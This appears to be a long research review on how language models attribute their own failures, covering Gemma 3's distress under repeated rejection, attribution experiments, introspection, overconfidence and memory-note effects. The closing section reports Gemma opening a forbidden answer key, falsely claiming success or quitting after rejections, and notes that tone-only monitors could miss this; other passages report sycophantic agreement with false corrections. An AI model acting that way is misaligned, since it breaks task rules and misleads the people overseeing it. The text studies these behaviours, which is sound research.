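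This account explains why base models would already produce some distress. It also fits the finding in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) that a base Gemma model internally orders emotion concepts from unpleasant to pleasant. This order correlates at .72 with people's ratings, and some of it was present in the fixed numbers that the model assigns to each word before it processes a sentence. Post-training therefore did not have to create the model's representation of despair. But a model can represent despair without expressing it, so the finding does not explain Gemma's outbursts.

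The account explains less about why Gemma differs from Qwen. Marks and colleagues suggest asking what sort of character would give the response in any training example. If Google had rewarded lavish apologies, for instance, Gemma might have learned to portray the Assistant as an anxious, self-reproachful character, including when a user rejected its work. This guess is plausible, but researchers would need the training data to check it.

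Gemma's worst responses also test Marks and colleagues' account, because a person in despair does not write "IM THE AMOUNT" or hundreds of sad faces. They could attribute these responses to the model's limited ability to portray a character, as they do with other unhuman behaviour. That may be true, but an account that covers both convincing and garbled portrayals is hard to refute with transcripts alone. They say they are unsure how complete their account is.

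### How far the result extends

The effect is robust in Gemma 3, where researchers have produced it with puzzles, factual questions and ordinary requests, and with several judges. It also appears outside Google's models. In an earlier, smaller test with puzzles, some of them solvable, Soligo and colleagues answered every response with "Incorrect." By the fifth turn, Gemma 27B averaged 4.13 and Phi-4-multimodal, a small Microsoft model, averaged 3.61. They tried many other models informally and found none as negative.

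In *failing to ragebait the new gemma*, Dhoot and Shah put Gemma 4 through the same kind of rejection. Its frustration rose with each turn and was slightly higher than other models', but it stayed far below Gemma 3's, and Gemma 4 never deleted itself. When they replaced each model's first six answers with frustrated ones, Gemma 3 continued in the same tone, while Gemma 4's frustration scores dropped sharply. They do not know what Google changed.

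Dhoot and Shah also scored Gemma 4's reasoning traces separately from its replies. The replies grew more frustrated while the reasoning stayed analytical. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, both grew more frustrated. The uncertainty in this experiment was large, but if the difference is real, some of Gemma 4's frustration may be a way of addressing an unhappy user and not part of how it works on the problem. Gemma 3, which showed the strongest effect, has no reasoning traces, so researchers can't make the same comparison for it.

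Dhoot and Shah note that the system card for two newer models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, still describes bursts of frustration. None of the repeated-rejection experiments covers the strongest models available at the end of 2026. The three follow-ups are also not fully independent of one another, since David Africa supervised or co-wrote all of them.

The evidence supports, at most, the claim that repeated rejection reliably produced distressed language in Gemma 3 and, less severely, in Gemini 2.5. It rarely did so in other large models of the same period. Most of the models tested did not respond this way, so the results do not support a claim about language models in general.

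### From frustration to explanation

It is tempting to conclude that Gemma 3 has a pessimistic explanatory style. The published responses show why a frustration score can't establish this:

| Model and words | Frustration score | Locus | Stability | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma: "I made a simple addition error" | 0 | Internal | Unstable | Specific |
| Gemma: "there may be an issue with this question" | 7 | External | Stable | Specific |
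| Gemma: "my reasoning process is flawed" | 7 | Internal | Probably stable | Global |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash: "frankly astounding inability to solve this puzzle" | 7 | Internal | Stable | Specific |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5: "This may not be a real thing" | 4 | External | Stable | Specific |

The scores come from Soligo and colleagues and apply to the whole response, while the other columns are an informal reading of the quoted words. The first two rows don't fit a simple link between frustration and self-blame. In the first, Gemma blamed itself for an arithmetic slip and said that it felt terrible, but the judge scored the response 0. In the second, more frustrated response, it wrote "I give up" with seven exclamation marks but gave a more accurate explanation, correctly suspecting that the puzzle was flawed. The puzzle asked it to turn $16 into $57 by adding $11, adding $15 and doubling, but the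 only possible results are $58, $69, $73 and $84.

The experiments also steered models towards blaming themselves. The prompt for one impossible puzzle falsely stated that the puzzle "has been verified to have at least one valid solution". A model that believed this had good reason to think that others could solve the puzzle, and Abramson and colleagues connect that belief with internal attributions. Self-blame on such a puzzle may therefore reflect the false statement more than the model's own habits. A fairer test of those habits would leave out the statement, or compare puzzles with and without it.

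Agreement with the user is also weak evidence of self-blame. Gemma and Gemini often began by saying that the user was absolutely right. This accepts the user's verdict without giving a cause for the failure, and the verdict was sometimes false. The questions included the capital of France, and one of Shah's problems asked for the price of a ball when a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, even if the user rejects that answer. A model that apologises for a correct answer may be deferring to the user without drawing any conclusion about its own ability.

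Models explained repeated rejection very differently in response to one WildChat request. The user asked about the "De Monsa rule", which may not exist, and rejected every answer. Claude said it did not know the rule and suspected the user was testing whether it would invent one. Grok accused the user of trying to force a response. The smaller Gemma model called its own performance unacceptable and then described the rule as part of American copyright law. Claude's explanation was probably the most accurate, and it gave Claude a reason to stop guessing. Gemma blamed itself for not providing the right information and continued to give answers that were probably false.

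Scoring rubrics can hide differences in who gets the blame. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) defines *acting distressed*, one of the behaviours its judge model scores, to include both collapse into self-deprecation and hostility towards the user. Combining the two is reasonable if the aim is to find models that lose their composure. But if insults do shift Gemma's blame from itself to the user, a judge using this definition would record no change.

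The same model can blame different things in different situations. When given impossible puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro called its own performance abysmal and said there were no excuses. It has also spent more than 1,400 hours in the AI Village, a project in which several agents have their own computers and share a chat. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* reports that it wrote a manifesto there claiming proof of a "hostile, intelligent adversary operating through the system". That explanation is stable and global but entirely external. It may have grown from real faults, because the project's staff had once had to repair Gemini's computer. In each setting Gemini blamed what its surroundings had made most obvious, since a user kept telling it that it was wrong in the puzzle conversations, while its tools kept failing in the Village.

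## Experiments that ask models what caused a failure

In the repeated-rejection experiments, models mentioned causes only in passing, in text that researchers were scoring for emotion. Other researchers have shown models a failure and asked directly what caused it. Most gave the models a choice between internal and external causes, so the answers concern locus and provide little evidence about stability or globality.

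### One failure, two roles

In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Bobo Li and colleagues tested whether a model judges a failure differently when told that the failure was its own. They had GPT-5.1 write 200 records of failures in ten areas, including coding, translation and customer service. Half involved a person and an AI agent, and half involved two agents. Each failure had two plausible causes. In one record, an agent asks another to "clean up" a file full of dead imports and unused functions. The second agent deletes 12 lines and updates no tests. The cause could be that the request was too vague or that the second agent didn't ask what it meant.

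Six models judged every record twice. In the actor role, the prompt told the model that it had carried out the work itself. In the observer role, it was reviewing another agent's work. Both times it had to choose between an internal cause, meaning a fault in the agent, and an external one. Adding up the published counts shows how many times out of 100 each model blamed the agent:

| Model | Person and agent: as actor | Person and agent: as observer | Two agents: as actor | Two agents: as observer |
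|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95 | 99 | 45 | 65 |
| GPT-5 | 73 | 94 | 43 | 56 |
| GPT-5-mini | 80 | 96 | 37 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85 | 96 | 39 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55 | 80 | 35 | 61 |
| QwQ-32B | 77 | 92 | 32 | 53 |

Every model blamed circumstances more often as actor than as observer, but the role changed the answer in only 6 to 39 cases out of 100. Some of those changes may be noise, since a model might answer differently if asked the same question twice. Random changes should go equally often in both directions. In eleven of the twelve comparisons, the shift towards blaming circumstances as actor was larger than chance would usually produce (p < .05 on a sign test). The exception is GPT-5.1 on the records involving a person, where only six answers changed.

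GPT-5.1 blamed the agent in both roles in 94 of those 100 cases, but in only 42 of the 100 cases involving two agents. The higher figure fits deference to users better than self-blame, because GPT-5.1 blamed the agent slightly more often when the agent was supposedly someone else. When a person had made the request, GPT-5.1 never put the fault outside the agent in both roles, but it did so 32 times when another agent had made the request.

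The gap could also come from how the records were written. For the cases involving a person, Li and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to write about an assistant that follows its instructions literally and misses what the user obviously wanted. Inferring what users want is part of an assistant's job, so blaming the assistant in these cases is defensible. Researchers could separate deference from fair judgment by changing only whether each record labels the requester as a person or an agent.

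In both roles, the models were judging work they had not done. A model that had made the mistake itself might have its own reasoning in the context and explain the failure differently. The forced choice also puts "I should have asked" and "I am incompetent" in the same category.

An agent's position in a chain of agents can also make it appear to excuse itself. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) initially found that GPT agents were much worse at tracing faults that began in their own company's part of a chain. With six companies, they were right 6.1 percent of the time about such faults and 37.2 percent about others. But the agent at the point where the researchers inserted a fault saw it in the material it received, so it blamed an earlier agent. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared agents at the same positions. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by giving both roles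 the same record.

### Failures with a known cause

When the cause of a failure is ambiguous, researchers can't check whether a model's explanation of it is correct. Li and colleagues therefore built a two-stage system that first retrieves evidence and then uses it to work out an answer. The tasks came from FinQA, which consists of questions about financial data, and Spider, which requires turning questions into database queries. A failure in the second stage was labeled external if necessary evidence was missing, and internal if the evidence was sufficient but the answer was still wrong. Correct answers received a third label.

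Qwen3-4B, a small model, chose the right label 51.2 percent of the time on FinQA and 33.0 percent on Spider. Larger models did not do much better on FinQA, where the best scored 54.9 percent. Asking a model to take both roles helped some models and slightly hurt others.

Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B using ReTAS (Reasoning via Thesis-Antithesis-Synthesis). GPT-5.1, given the correct label, wrote example reasoning in three steps. The thesis is a first reaction typical of the role, such as a frustrated agent complaining that it lacks information. The antithesis checks that reaction against the evidence, and the synthesis states the cause and whether to search again, revise the answer or confirm it. For each question, GPT-5.1 wrote one version that began defensively and another that began critically, and both had to reach the same conclusion.

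After Qwen3-4B had learned to imitate these examples, a second stage of training had it write eight responses to each question and reinforced the better ones. The reward was

*R* = *R*₁ + 2*R*₂ + 4*R*₃,

where *R*₁ is for using the three-step format, *R*₂ for naming the correct cause and *R*₃ for the correct final answer. Accuracy at naming causes rose to 71.2 percent on FinQA and 61.4 percent on Spider. On FinQA, the share of cases in which the model blamed circumstances as actor but the agent as observer fell to 5.4 percent, compared with 22.7 percent when the untrained model took both roles. Without the reward for naming the correct cause, this share was 16.8 percent, so rewarding correct answers alone was not enough to make the explanations consistent.

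The training clearly improved the model on both Spider and FinQA, but only the FinQA result shows that it could diagnose failures better than a fixed guess. Spider's 1,034 evaluation cases included 672 correct answers, 278 internal failures and 84 external ones. If the accuracy figure covers all of them, a model that always reported that its answer was correct would score 65 percent. If it covers only the failures, a model that always blamed itself would score 77 percent. Both would beat ReTAS. On FinQA the equivalent scores are 42 and 64 percent, and ReTAS beats both.

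The trained model also blamed the agent less often in the ambiguous cases involving a person. Li and colleagues take this as a sign of fairer judgment, but those cases have no correct answer, so less self-blame is not necessarily more accurate.

### Explanations after the answer is revealed

Lee asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers about happiness to their authors, who were 17, 28 and 45. She then revealed the authors and asked each model what had led to its guesses. Only 4 of 603 explanations blamed the text or the setup, and DeepSeek V4 gave three of them.

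The 603 explanations include those from sessions in which the model matched everyone correctly, so this result does not mean that models accepted responsibility for 599 errors. Lee also searched for specific phrases, so her count would miss external explanations worded in other ways.

Blaming the text would also have been partly right, because Lee chose answers that defy expectations. The 17-year-old's was the most formal, and the 45-year-old's was a casual one about hockey tickets. But the task was still possible, since Claude Fable 5 got 94 percent of the matches right when it saw the answers without added context.

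DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical model. It used a form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations and began 108 of them by thanking the user. When it saw the answers without added context, it matched only 23 percent correctly, below the 33 percent expected from guessing, and its average confidence was 88 percent. Every session started afresh, so it had no chance to learn from its own criticism. Lee suggests giving a model the task again in the same conversation, after it has explained its error.

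The self-criticism may have been accurate. DeepSeek V4 attributed the 17-year-old's answer to an adult in 38 of 42 sessions, so whatever caused the mistake was stable. But all 38 mistakes concerned the same short text, so they support "I consistently misread this answer" but not the broader claim "I misjudge teenagers' writing", which would need to be tested on many more texts.

### Assigned personas

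Some experiments give models a personality before asking for explanations. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) paired 800 agents, all running Llama-3.3-70B, in a foraging game. Each agent's instructions described it as risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking. Each partner chose a location, and the pair foraged at the midpoint. Riskier locations offered more food but also a higher chance that a predator would catch the pair. After each round, each agent divided the credit or blame between itself and its partner.

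People who played the same game took a larger share of the credit for successes than of the blame for failures, by 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.031 for the agents. The smaller gap could mean that the agents were fairer, or it could reflect that they gave the middle rating 74 percent of the time. Their ratings did partly follow the facts, since agents took more responsibility when they had chosen a riskier location than their partner had. But they could not use the scale to say that the personality the researchers had written for them was an important cause of their choices. If instructions count as external, "I was told to seek risk" would be an accurate external explanation.

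Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, show that a persona can influence the reasons a model gives. Their agents could take a small reward at any time or wait 20 steps for a larger one, as in the marshmallow experiments with children. Some instructions gave the agent an age or a craving for marshmallows. Among agents that took the reward early, those playing a child gave impulse or craving as the reason 54 percent of the time. Those playing an older person did so 19 percent of the time and mostly weighed costs and benefits instead.

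The agents in Bogdanov and colleagues' study wrote their reasons just before taking the reward early, which the paper calls a failure, so they were justifying a choice rather than explaining a past failure. Some of the reasons also may not describe a language model accurately. Among agents that gave in near the end, 20 percent cited fatigue or something similar, although waiting does not tire a model as it tires a person.

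In *Talent or Luck?*, Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) found that three models' explanations of other people's failures varied with the person's gender, nationality, race and religion. This is evidence of social bias, but it does not show how a model would explain its own mistakes.

### Interviews and questionnaires

Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2026) treated chatbots as psychotherapy clients in *When AI Takes the Couch*, a study first released in December 2025. The researchers played a reassuring therapist and asked open questions about the past, work, relationships and failure. They did not suggest that training had been traumatic, but Gemini's answers described it that way. The answers described an existence that rested on a "fear of being wrong", compared the people who had shaped Gemini's behaviour to strict parents, and included the statement "I would rather be useless than be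 wrong."

In this account, Gemini describes a lasting trait, perfectionism, and where it came from. It does not explain why it failed at any particular task, so most of the account would yield no event–explanation unit. The account is also wrong in at least one detail, a claimed "specific memory" of an expensive public error about the James Webb telescope. Bard, an earlier Google chatbot, made that error in a 2023 demonstration. The interviews used Gemini 3, whose information about the error probably came only from what people had written about it.

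The interviewer's manner strongly affected the answers. In a later experiment, Khadangi and colleagues ended 100 sessions with a seven-question anxiety scale, scored from 0 to 21. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini averaged 13.1 after talking with a warm therapist and 14.0 after talking with one who reframed their answers in the style of cognitive therapy. They averaged 0.04 after a neutral interviewer and zero after one who declined to discuss feelings. The models recognised the questionnaire every time. Layout also affected the scores, with one version of ChatGPT scoring 12 when the questions came one at a time and 0 when they came together. Claude repeatedly declined to play the client.

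Khadangi and colleagues argue that these answers are more than role-play, because similar themes appeared in the first answer of a new conversation and in a performance review with no therapist. But many of the themes they counted are facts about language models, such as having been trained and working under constraints. The emotional themes depended much more on the prompt. They fell to 0.27 per answer when the interviewer declined to discuss feelings, while the technical themes stayed at 2.74. None of the 175 answers expressed shame when the instructions required the models to describe themselves in the third person, without emotional language. The study is therefore better evidence that models readily describe their training than that they have a lasting tendency to feel ashamed or blame themselves.

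No published study appears to have given models the Attributional Style Questionnaire (ASQ). *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) uses the same abbreviation for the Attachment Style Quiz, which concerns relationships. According to Zhou and colleagues, the attributional questionnaire offers limited insight into how people's explanations change over time. It would probably miss the kind of escalation Gemini showed within a single debugging session.

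A model's score would also be hard to interpret. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 other questionnaires on subjects as different as empathy, self-esteem and inner speech. A single dimension still accounted for 47.1 percent of the variation in scores between models. It seemed to reflect partly how readily a model claims to have inner experiences and partly how strongly it prefers socially approved answers. Scores on this dimension ranged from about −10 to 8 across the 50 models, with Gemini 2.5 Flash at 5.52 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at −7.54. A model might therefore score as pessimistic mainly because it was willing to answer as if it had a human life.

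Rewriting the questions for models may not solve this. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used 300 statements about things chatbots do, such as agreeing too readily with users or refusing harmless requests. Each model answered each statement 30 times. The models described themselves consistently, but their descriptions matched their behaviour on only one of the measured traits, wordiness. A researcher using an attributional questionnaire should replace its imaginary job searches with failures from the model's own work, then compare the answers with the explanations the same model gives while working.

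The wording of a question can also suggest its answer. "What did you do wrong?" implies an internal cause, while "What went wrong?" allows any cause. If a model's self-blame disappears when the wording changes, the original wording at least partly caused it.

### Can a model know why it failed?

A model can often work out why it failed without any special knowledge of itself. If it edited the wrong file, it can find the mistake by reading the log, as anyone else could. This is not always easy, since *HPFA* (2026) notes that models struggle to locate mistakes in reasoning. But some causes don't appear in the log. For example, a model would need information about its own processing to tell whether a wrong answer came from a memorised example or a faulty calculation.

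Philosophers call this kind of knowledge privileged access. A person can know that she is hungry without watching herself, while others have to infer it from her behaviour. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains how a model can seem to have such access without having it. One study found that a model could correctly report its temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. Later work found that its reports followed the style of the text it had just written rather than the setting, so anyone reading that text could have made the same guess.

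The evidence that models have access to their own internal states is mixed. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined two kinds of test that models had seemed to pass. In one, models predicted labels derived from their internal states, but simple classifiers that saw only the input did equally well. In the other, models had to detect when researchers had tampered with their internal states, but they could not reliably distinguish this from a change to the input. This suggests that they were detecting an anomaly without identifying its source.

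*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) is more favourable to the idea that models can report on their internal states. Its experiments changed a model's internal states while keeping the visible text the same, and the model's reports changed as a result. The model must therefore have had some information that was not in the text. This does not show that the model could explain an ordinary mistake, because noticing a disturbance a researcher has introduced is a narrower task than working out which of many normal processes led to a wrong answer.

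People can also be wrong about the causes of their own behavior. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments by Nisbett and Wilson in which participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that could not have been the real causes. Someone who needs to know why a model failed should therefore treat its explanation as a hypothesis and test it, for example by restoring the missing file and running the task again.

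### Predicting success

A model that can't explain why it fails may still be able to estimate roughly how often it fails. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success, but most gave somewhat higher estimates for tasks they could do than for tasks they couldn't.

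A second experiment tested whether failure made models more realistic about their chances of success. Each model received nine job offers one at a time, with earlier results kept in its context. It earned a dollar for each success and lost one for each failure. The researchers chose tasks that the model had an even chance of being able to do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to decline about half the jobs, while GPT-4.1 continued to accept nearly as many as before. By the ninth offer, every model still estimated its chance of success at above 50 percent on average.

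Even Claude improved only by becoming more cautious overall, which raised its profits. It did not get better at telling which jobs it could do. In attributional terms, it acted on a general lesson ("I fail at these jobs more often than I expect") but did not learn a specific one ("I fail at this type of job").

Agents show the same optimism on longer tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents that succeeded 22 percent of the time predicted a 77 percent success rate. Estimates made before starting tended to distinguish successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work, though the difference was not always significant. Asking the agent to look for bugs gave the most realistic estimates. *Blind Spots* (2026) tested newer models on command-line tasks and found that predicted success exceeded actual success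 by 13 to 15 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and 38 to 41 points for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

These results seem to conflict with Gemma's despair after repeated rejection, but they come from different models and situations. Models overestimate their chance of success when researchers calmly ask them to estimate it, though some write that they are incapable after several rejections. Nobody seems to have asked a model for its chance of success immediately after it wrote this. If it still answered 80 percent, its statement would be a poor guide to its expectations, which cause giving up in the reformulated theory.

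### When "I cannot do this kind of task" is correct

Most models err towards optimism, so an admission of inability is not necessarily pessimistic. "I cannot do this kind of task" correctly attributes failure to a stable cause if the model would keep failing at such tasks in new conversations, even with the necessary information and working tools, and the cause lies in the model.

One failure is rarely enough to show that a model usually fails at a kind of task, because a model that succeeds nine times in ten still fails once in ten. Repeated failures in one conversation are weak evidence, since earlier mistakes can influence later attempts. Separate attempts at different tasks of the same kind are better evidence. If a model failed all of 20 such attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 14 percent, because a model with that rate would fail 20 times in a row about 5 percent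 of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). The model would be justified in saying that it rarely succeeds at such tasks, but not that it can never do them.

The cause also has to be internal. It is external if no person or other model could do the task, as with the impossible number puzzles, or if the model succeeds once someone gives it a missing tool. It can also be a setting. Barkan and colleagues switched off extended reasoning in their first two experiments, and a model that failed there might succeed with it on. Its accurate explanation would then be "I can't do this without more working".

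A pessimistic attribution can be correct about locus and stability and still be too broad. If a model fails 20 tasks that involve one obscure file format, the failures support a claim about its ability with that format, but not about its programming ability in general.

A model can also make a correct claim about its limits without having examined itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may accurately describe itself as "a transformer-based language model" simply because it was trained to. Training could also teach a model about its weaknesses, but that information might describe older models. A model that says language models cannot count letters may be repeating a limitation it no longer has, and a short test would show whether it can count them.

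In ordinary use, a model rarely has a record of 20 separate attempts. After three failures in one conversation, it can accurately report what it tried and what happened each time, and say that it has not found the cause. It can also recommend a stronger model or a human expert without claiming that it could never do the task.

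## Whether self-blame changes later performance

A model that has just written "I am not capable of this" may do worse on its next attempt for several reasons. First, the failed attempt is still in the context and can lead the model to repeat the mistake. Second, the sentence itself might lower performance, since it also stays in the context or in a memory file that the model reads later. Third, the failures may put the model into an internal state that produces both the sentence and the poor attempt. Deleting the sentence would improve the next attempt only if the second explanation holds.

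This third possibility needs care because a language model doesn't carry a mood from one message to the next as a person does. Any state it is in on the eighth turn comes from the text in its context at that point. Researchers can separate the three routes by editing that text. If the explanation matters, changing only the explanation should change what the model does next. No published experiment appears to have made this edit with self-blame and then measured task success, but several have tested parts of it.

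### Failures that stay in the context

Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how past errors affect later performance on a simple task. A model kept a running total over many turns, and the researchers inserted mistakes into a chosen share of its recorded earlier turns. The more mistakes the record contained, the more new ones the model made. Larger models were affected too, but models that reasoned before answering were much less affected.

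The altered record contained no self-criticism, so a model can do worse after failing even if it never comments on the failure. This fits the finding in *Feedback That Backfires* that small models tend to repeat a command they have just seen fail. Any study that finds poor performance after self-blame first has to rule out the failure itself as the cause.

Shah came closer to isolating the effect of the wording. He took conversations in which Gemma 3 27B had reached a frustration score of at least 6 by the fifth or tenth turn, and rewrote all its earlier replies in a calm, neutral tone. He kept the factual content the same, so the context still included the failed answers and the user's rejections. As the user kept rejecting Gemma's answers, the frustration score returned to 5 or above within five to seven more turns.

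A second version replaced the self-criticism with encouragement, for example by changing "I find this challenging" to "this is a great opportunity to think deeply". Frustration returned about as quickly. Gemma's responses also sometimes mentioned the mismatch and questioned why the user kept calling the model wrong if it had been calm all along, before giving in to the rejection. Shah concludes that frustration is "regenerated situationally" rather than stored in the history.

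The result shows that Gemma can become frustrated again without its earlier self-critical wording, but not that the wording had no effect. In the experiments by Soligo and colleagues, Gemma's average score took seven rejections to reach 5.5 in a new conversation. Frustration therefore took almost as long to return after the rewrite as it normally takes to develop, even though Gemma had become frustrated early in these conversations. The calm history may have reset Gemma to near its starting point. Frustrated replies could then accumulate again, because Shah rewrote only the replies before the cut.

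Removing only the emotional language from the history on every turn would test this. Soligo and colleagues' placeholder experiment was similar, and frustration rose much less in it, but the placeholder also hid the failed attempts. The two experiments suggest that rejection is enough to start the frustration and that something in Gemma's own replies makes it worse.

In another test, Soligo and colleagues cut off extremely frustrated responses 200 tokens before the end, reworded them, and had several models continue them. None of the models consistently recovered from the frustration, as one would expect of systems trained to continue text.

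All of these frustration experiments measured tone. Soligo and colleagues did not measure whether distress worsened performance, although Jhaveri and colleagues list "worse task performance" among their findings. Most of the responses in the Soligo study concerned puzzles with no solution, which a calm model would also have failed. The study did report Gemma's scores on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks, but these were to check that further training had not damaged the model, and Gemma took the tests without being rejected first. The study's evidence that distress disrupts work consists of news reports about Gemini and a few refusals, such as one in which Gemini 2.5 Flash said it would no longer respond to messages saying "Wrong". Soligo and colleagues write that their tests mostly drew out self-deprecation and not changes in behaviour.

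### Lessons saved in memory

Many agents write notes for their future runs, so a model's explanation can outlast the conversation. If an agent notes during an outage that a tool is unreliable, it may read that note long after the outage has ended.

Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested whether a chance failure can mislead an agent in this way. In each of the study's 256 invented settings, an agent regularly performs a task, such as sending invoices or exporting sales records, using either of two tools that cost the same. A log covers the last 180 to 365 runs of each tool. The better tool succeeded in 80 to 93 percent of its runs and the worse one in 50 to 70 percent.

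In the most important condition, an agent had sensibly chosen the better tool, which then failed with a temporary error. A model read the record of that run and wrote a lesson, following instructions from ReasoningBank, an existing memory system for agents. A fresh session of the same model then received the log, the result of the previous run and the lesson, and named the tool it would call first. The settings were designed so that one more failure could not make the better tool look worse than the other.

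Eleven models gave 90,084 valid answers across all conditions. When they had a lesson written from a chance failure of the better tool, they chose the worse tool in 11.6 percent of cases. The figure was 0.4 percent with an irrelevant note in place of that lesson, and also 0.4 percent with a lesson written from a run in which the better tool had succeeded.

The main measure also allows for choices that would have differed anyway. After a success, models chose the worse tool 0.1 percent of the time with either the matching lesson or the irrelevant note, so the effect is

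(11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points.

The models only named a tool and did not run it, so the effect on success has to be estimated. In a sample setting, the two tools had succeeded in 202 and 145 of 240 runs, or 84 and 60 percent. Choosing the worse one 11.2 percentage points more often would lower the overall success rate by about 2.7 points. That is small for one decision, but the loss would recur for an agent that keeps the note.

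There were also large differences between models that the average doesn't show, and six models were clearly affected. The table shows how often each chose the worse tool after a chance failure when given, in order, a lesson written under the standard instructions, the irrelevant note, and lessons written under two altered versions of the instructions.

| Model | Standard instructions | Irrelevant note | Added advice to judge the decision | One instruction for all outcomes |
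|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 4.3% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 0.0% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 0.0% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 0.0% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| All eleven models | 11.6% | 0.4% | 7.5% | 3.1% |

Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in the conditions used for the main measure. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna showed small effects of 4.7 and 3.1 points, which did not meet the study's standard for a detection. Each model read only its own lessons, so the differences could come from how it writes lessons or how it reads them. In one lesson, Claude Opus 5.5 described the failure as "expected variance" and noted that it did not show the choice was wrong.

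ReasoningBank normally uses separate instructions for successes and failures. After a failure, the model is instructed to consider why the run failed and how to prevent this in future, which assumes that something was wrong with the run. The first alteration added three sentences instructing the model to judge the decision by what the agent had known beforehand, and to recommend a change only if the decision was unsound by that standard. The second used the same instruction after successes and failures, and had the model say so if nothing needed to change. The second alteration lowered the rate further on average, but it made two changes at once, and the study did not formally compare the two versions. Neither alteration helped Mistral Large 4 much.

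The altered instructions could also have a drawback. Every failure in the study was temporary, and an agent that learns to ignore such failures might be slow to notice when a tool is permanently broken.

The study shows how an explanation can become too stable, though it doesn't test self-blame, because these lessons concern tools. The cause of the failure was temporary, but the lesson was written as lasting advice. The effect was 4.2 points in settings where the log included a note that failures were independent one-off events, and 18.1 points where it didn't. Without that note, a continuing fault was a reasonable inference, so not all of the 18.1 points were clear errors.

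Models also apply some lessons too widely. Nakayashiki prints three lessons that changed a model's choice. Each advised switching tools if an error occurred *during* a run, but the model that read it applied the advice to its first choice of tool on the next run. A model might also apply "I am bad at exporting records" too widely, but this would have to happen differently, since the sentence names no other tool to switch to.

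The lesson had almost no effect without a recent failure. When the same note appeared after a reported success, models chose the worse tool only 0.2 percent of the time. The study did not test a note that recorded the failure without giving advice, so it cannot show whether the advice mattered or whether a second mention of the failure would have been enough.

An explanation can also influence a model when a bare instruction does not. In some sessions, a note told the model to use the worse tool on every run without giving a reason. Kimi K3 ignored the note in all 1,024 cases and Grok 4.7 in all but four, yet their own lessons misled both models. Testing whether a model resists planted instructions would not reveal this weakness.

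### Reading and changing internal states

At each step, a model's internal activity is a long list of numbers, which can be written as a vector *h*. To find a pattern associated with, say, desperation, researchers record *h* while the model reads desperate passages and again while it reads comparison passages. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction,

*v* = average *h* (desperate) − average *h* (comparison).

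A *probe* measures how far the activity lies along that direction in a new conversation, usually with the dot product *h* · *v*. *Steering* changes the activity from *h* to *h* + α*v* while the model is running, where α sets the strength and sign of the change.

A probe can show that an activation pattern and a behaviour occur together, and steering can show that the pattern affects the behaviour, but only at strengths and in combinations that may never arise naturally. Strong steering in any direction can also disrupt a model, so researchers need to compare the results with those from steering with random vectors of the same size.

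Jhaveri and colleagues used both methods to test whether rejection changes what Gemma 3 27B does as well as how it sounds. They wrote 72 scenarios in which the user rejected up to seven answers or gave the same number of neutral replies. Gemma then had an opportunity to misbehave by claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle, opening a forbidden answer key, agreeing with a false statement, or quitting, depending on the scenario.

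Gemma misbehaved 49 percent of the time after seven neutral replies and 65 percent of the time after seven rejections. The 95 percent interval for the increase is 10.9 to 20 percentage points. Almost all of the increase came from Gemma opening the answer key, which it did 38 percentage points more often after rejections. In one case it wrote, "I have exhausted all logical approaches", and said it would now read the file.

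Gemma could have quit, as the theory of helplessness predicts, but the increase came almost entirely from continuing by a forbidden method. The quoted reason also doesn't mention a lack of ability. It is that the legitimate methods had been used up, which is close to the truth because the puzzle was impossible.

Probes for frustration and desperation, which the researchers had built from unrelated stories about setbacks, partly predicted the misbehaviour. Among conversations with the same number of rejections, a probe reading one standard deviation higher was associated with a 0.27 increase in the log-odds of misbehaviour, enough to turn a 50 percent chance into about 57 percent. The judge model's frustration score for the same reply did not predict misbehaviour. If this result holds up, a monitor that checks only the emotional tone of a model's replies could miss the riskiest conversations.

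The prediction is weaker evidence than the increase, because the researchers added some of the statistical controls during the analysis. It also does not establish that a distressed state caused the rule-breaking. A model can infer from a rejection, but not from "Okay", that it still lacks the right answer. The answer key is therefore more useful after seven rejections, even to a model with no distressed state.

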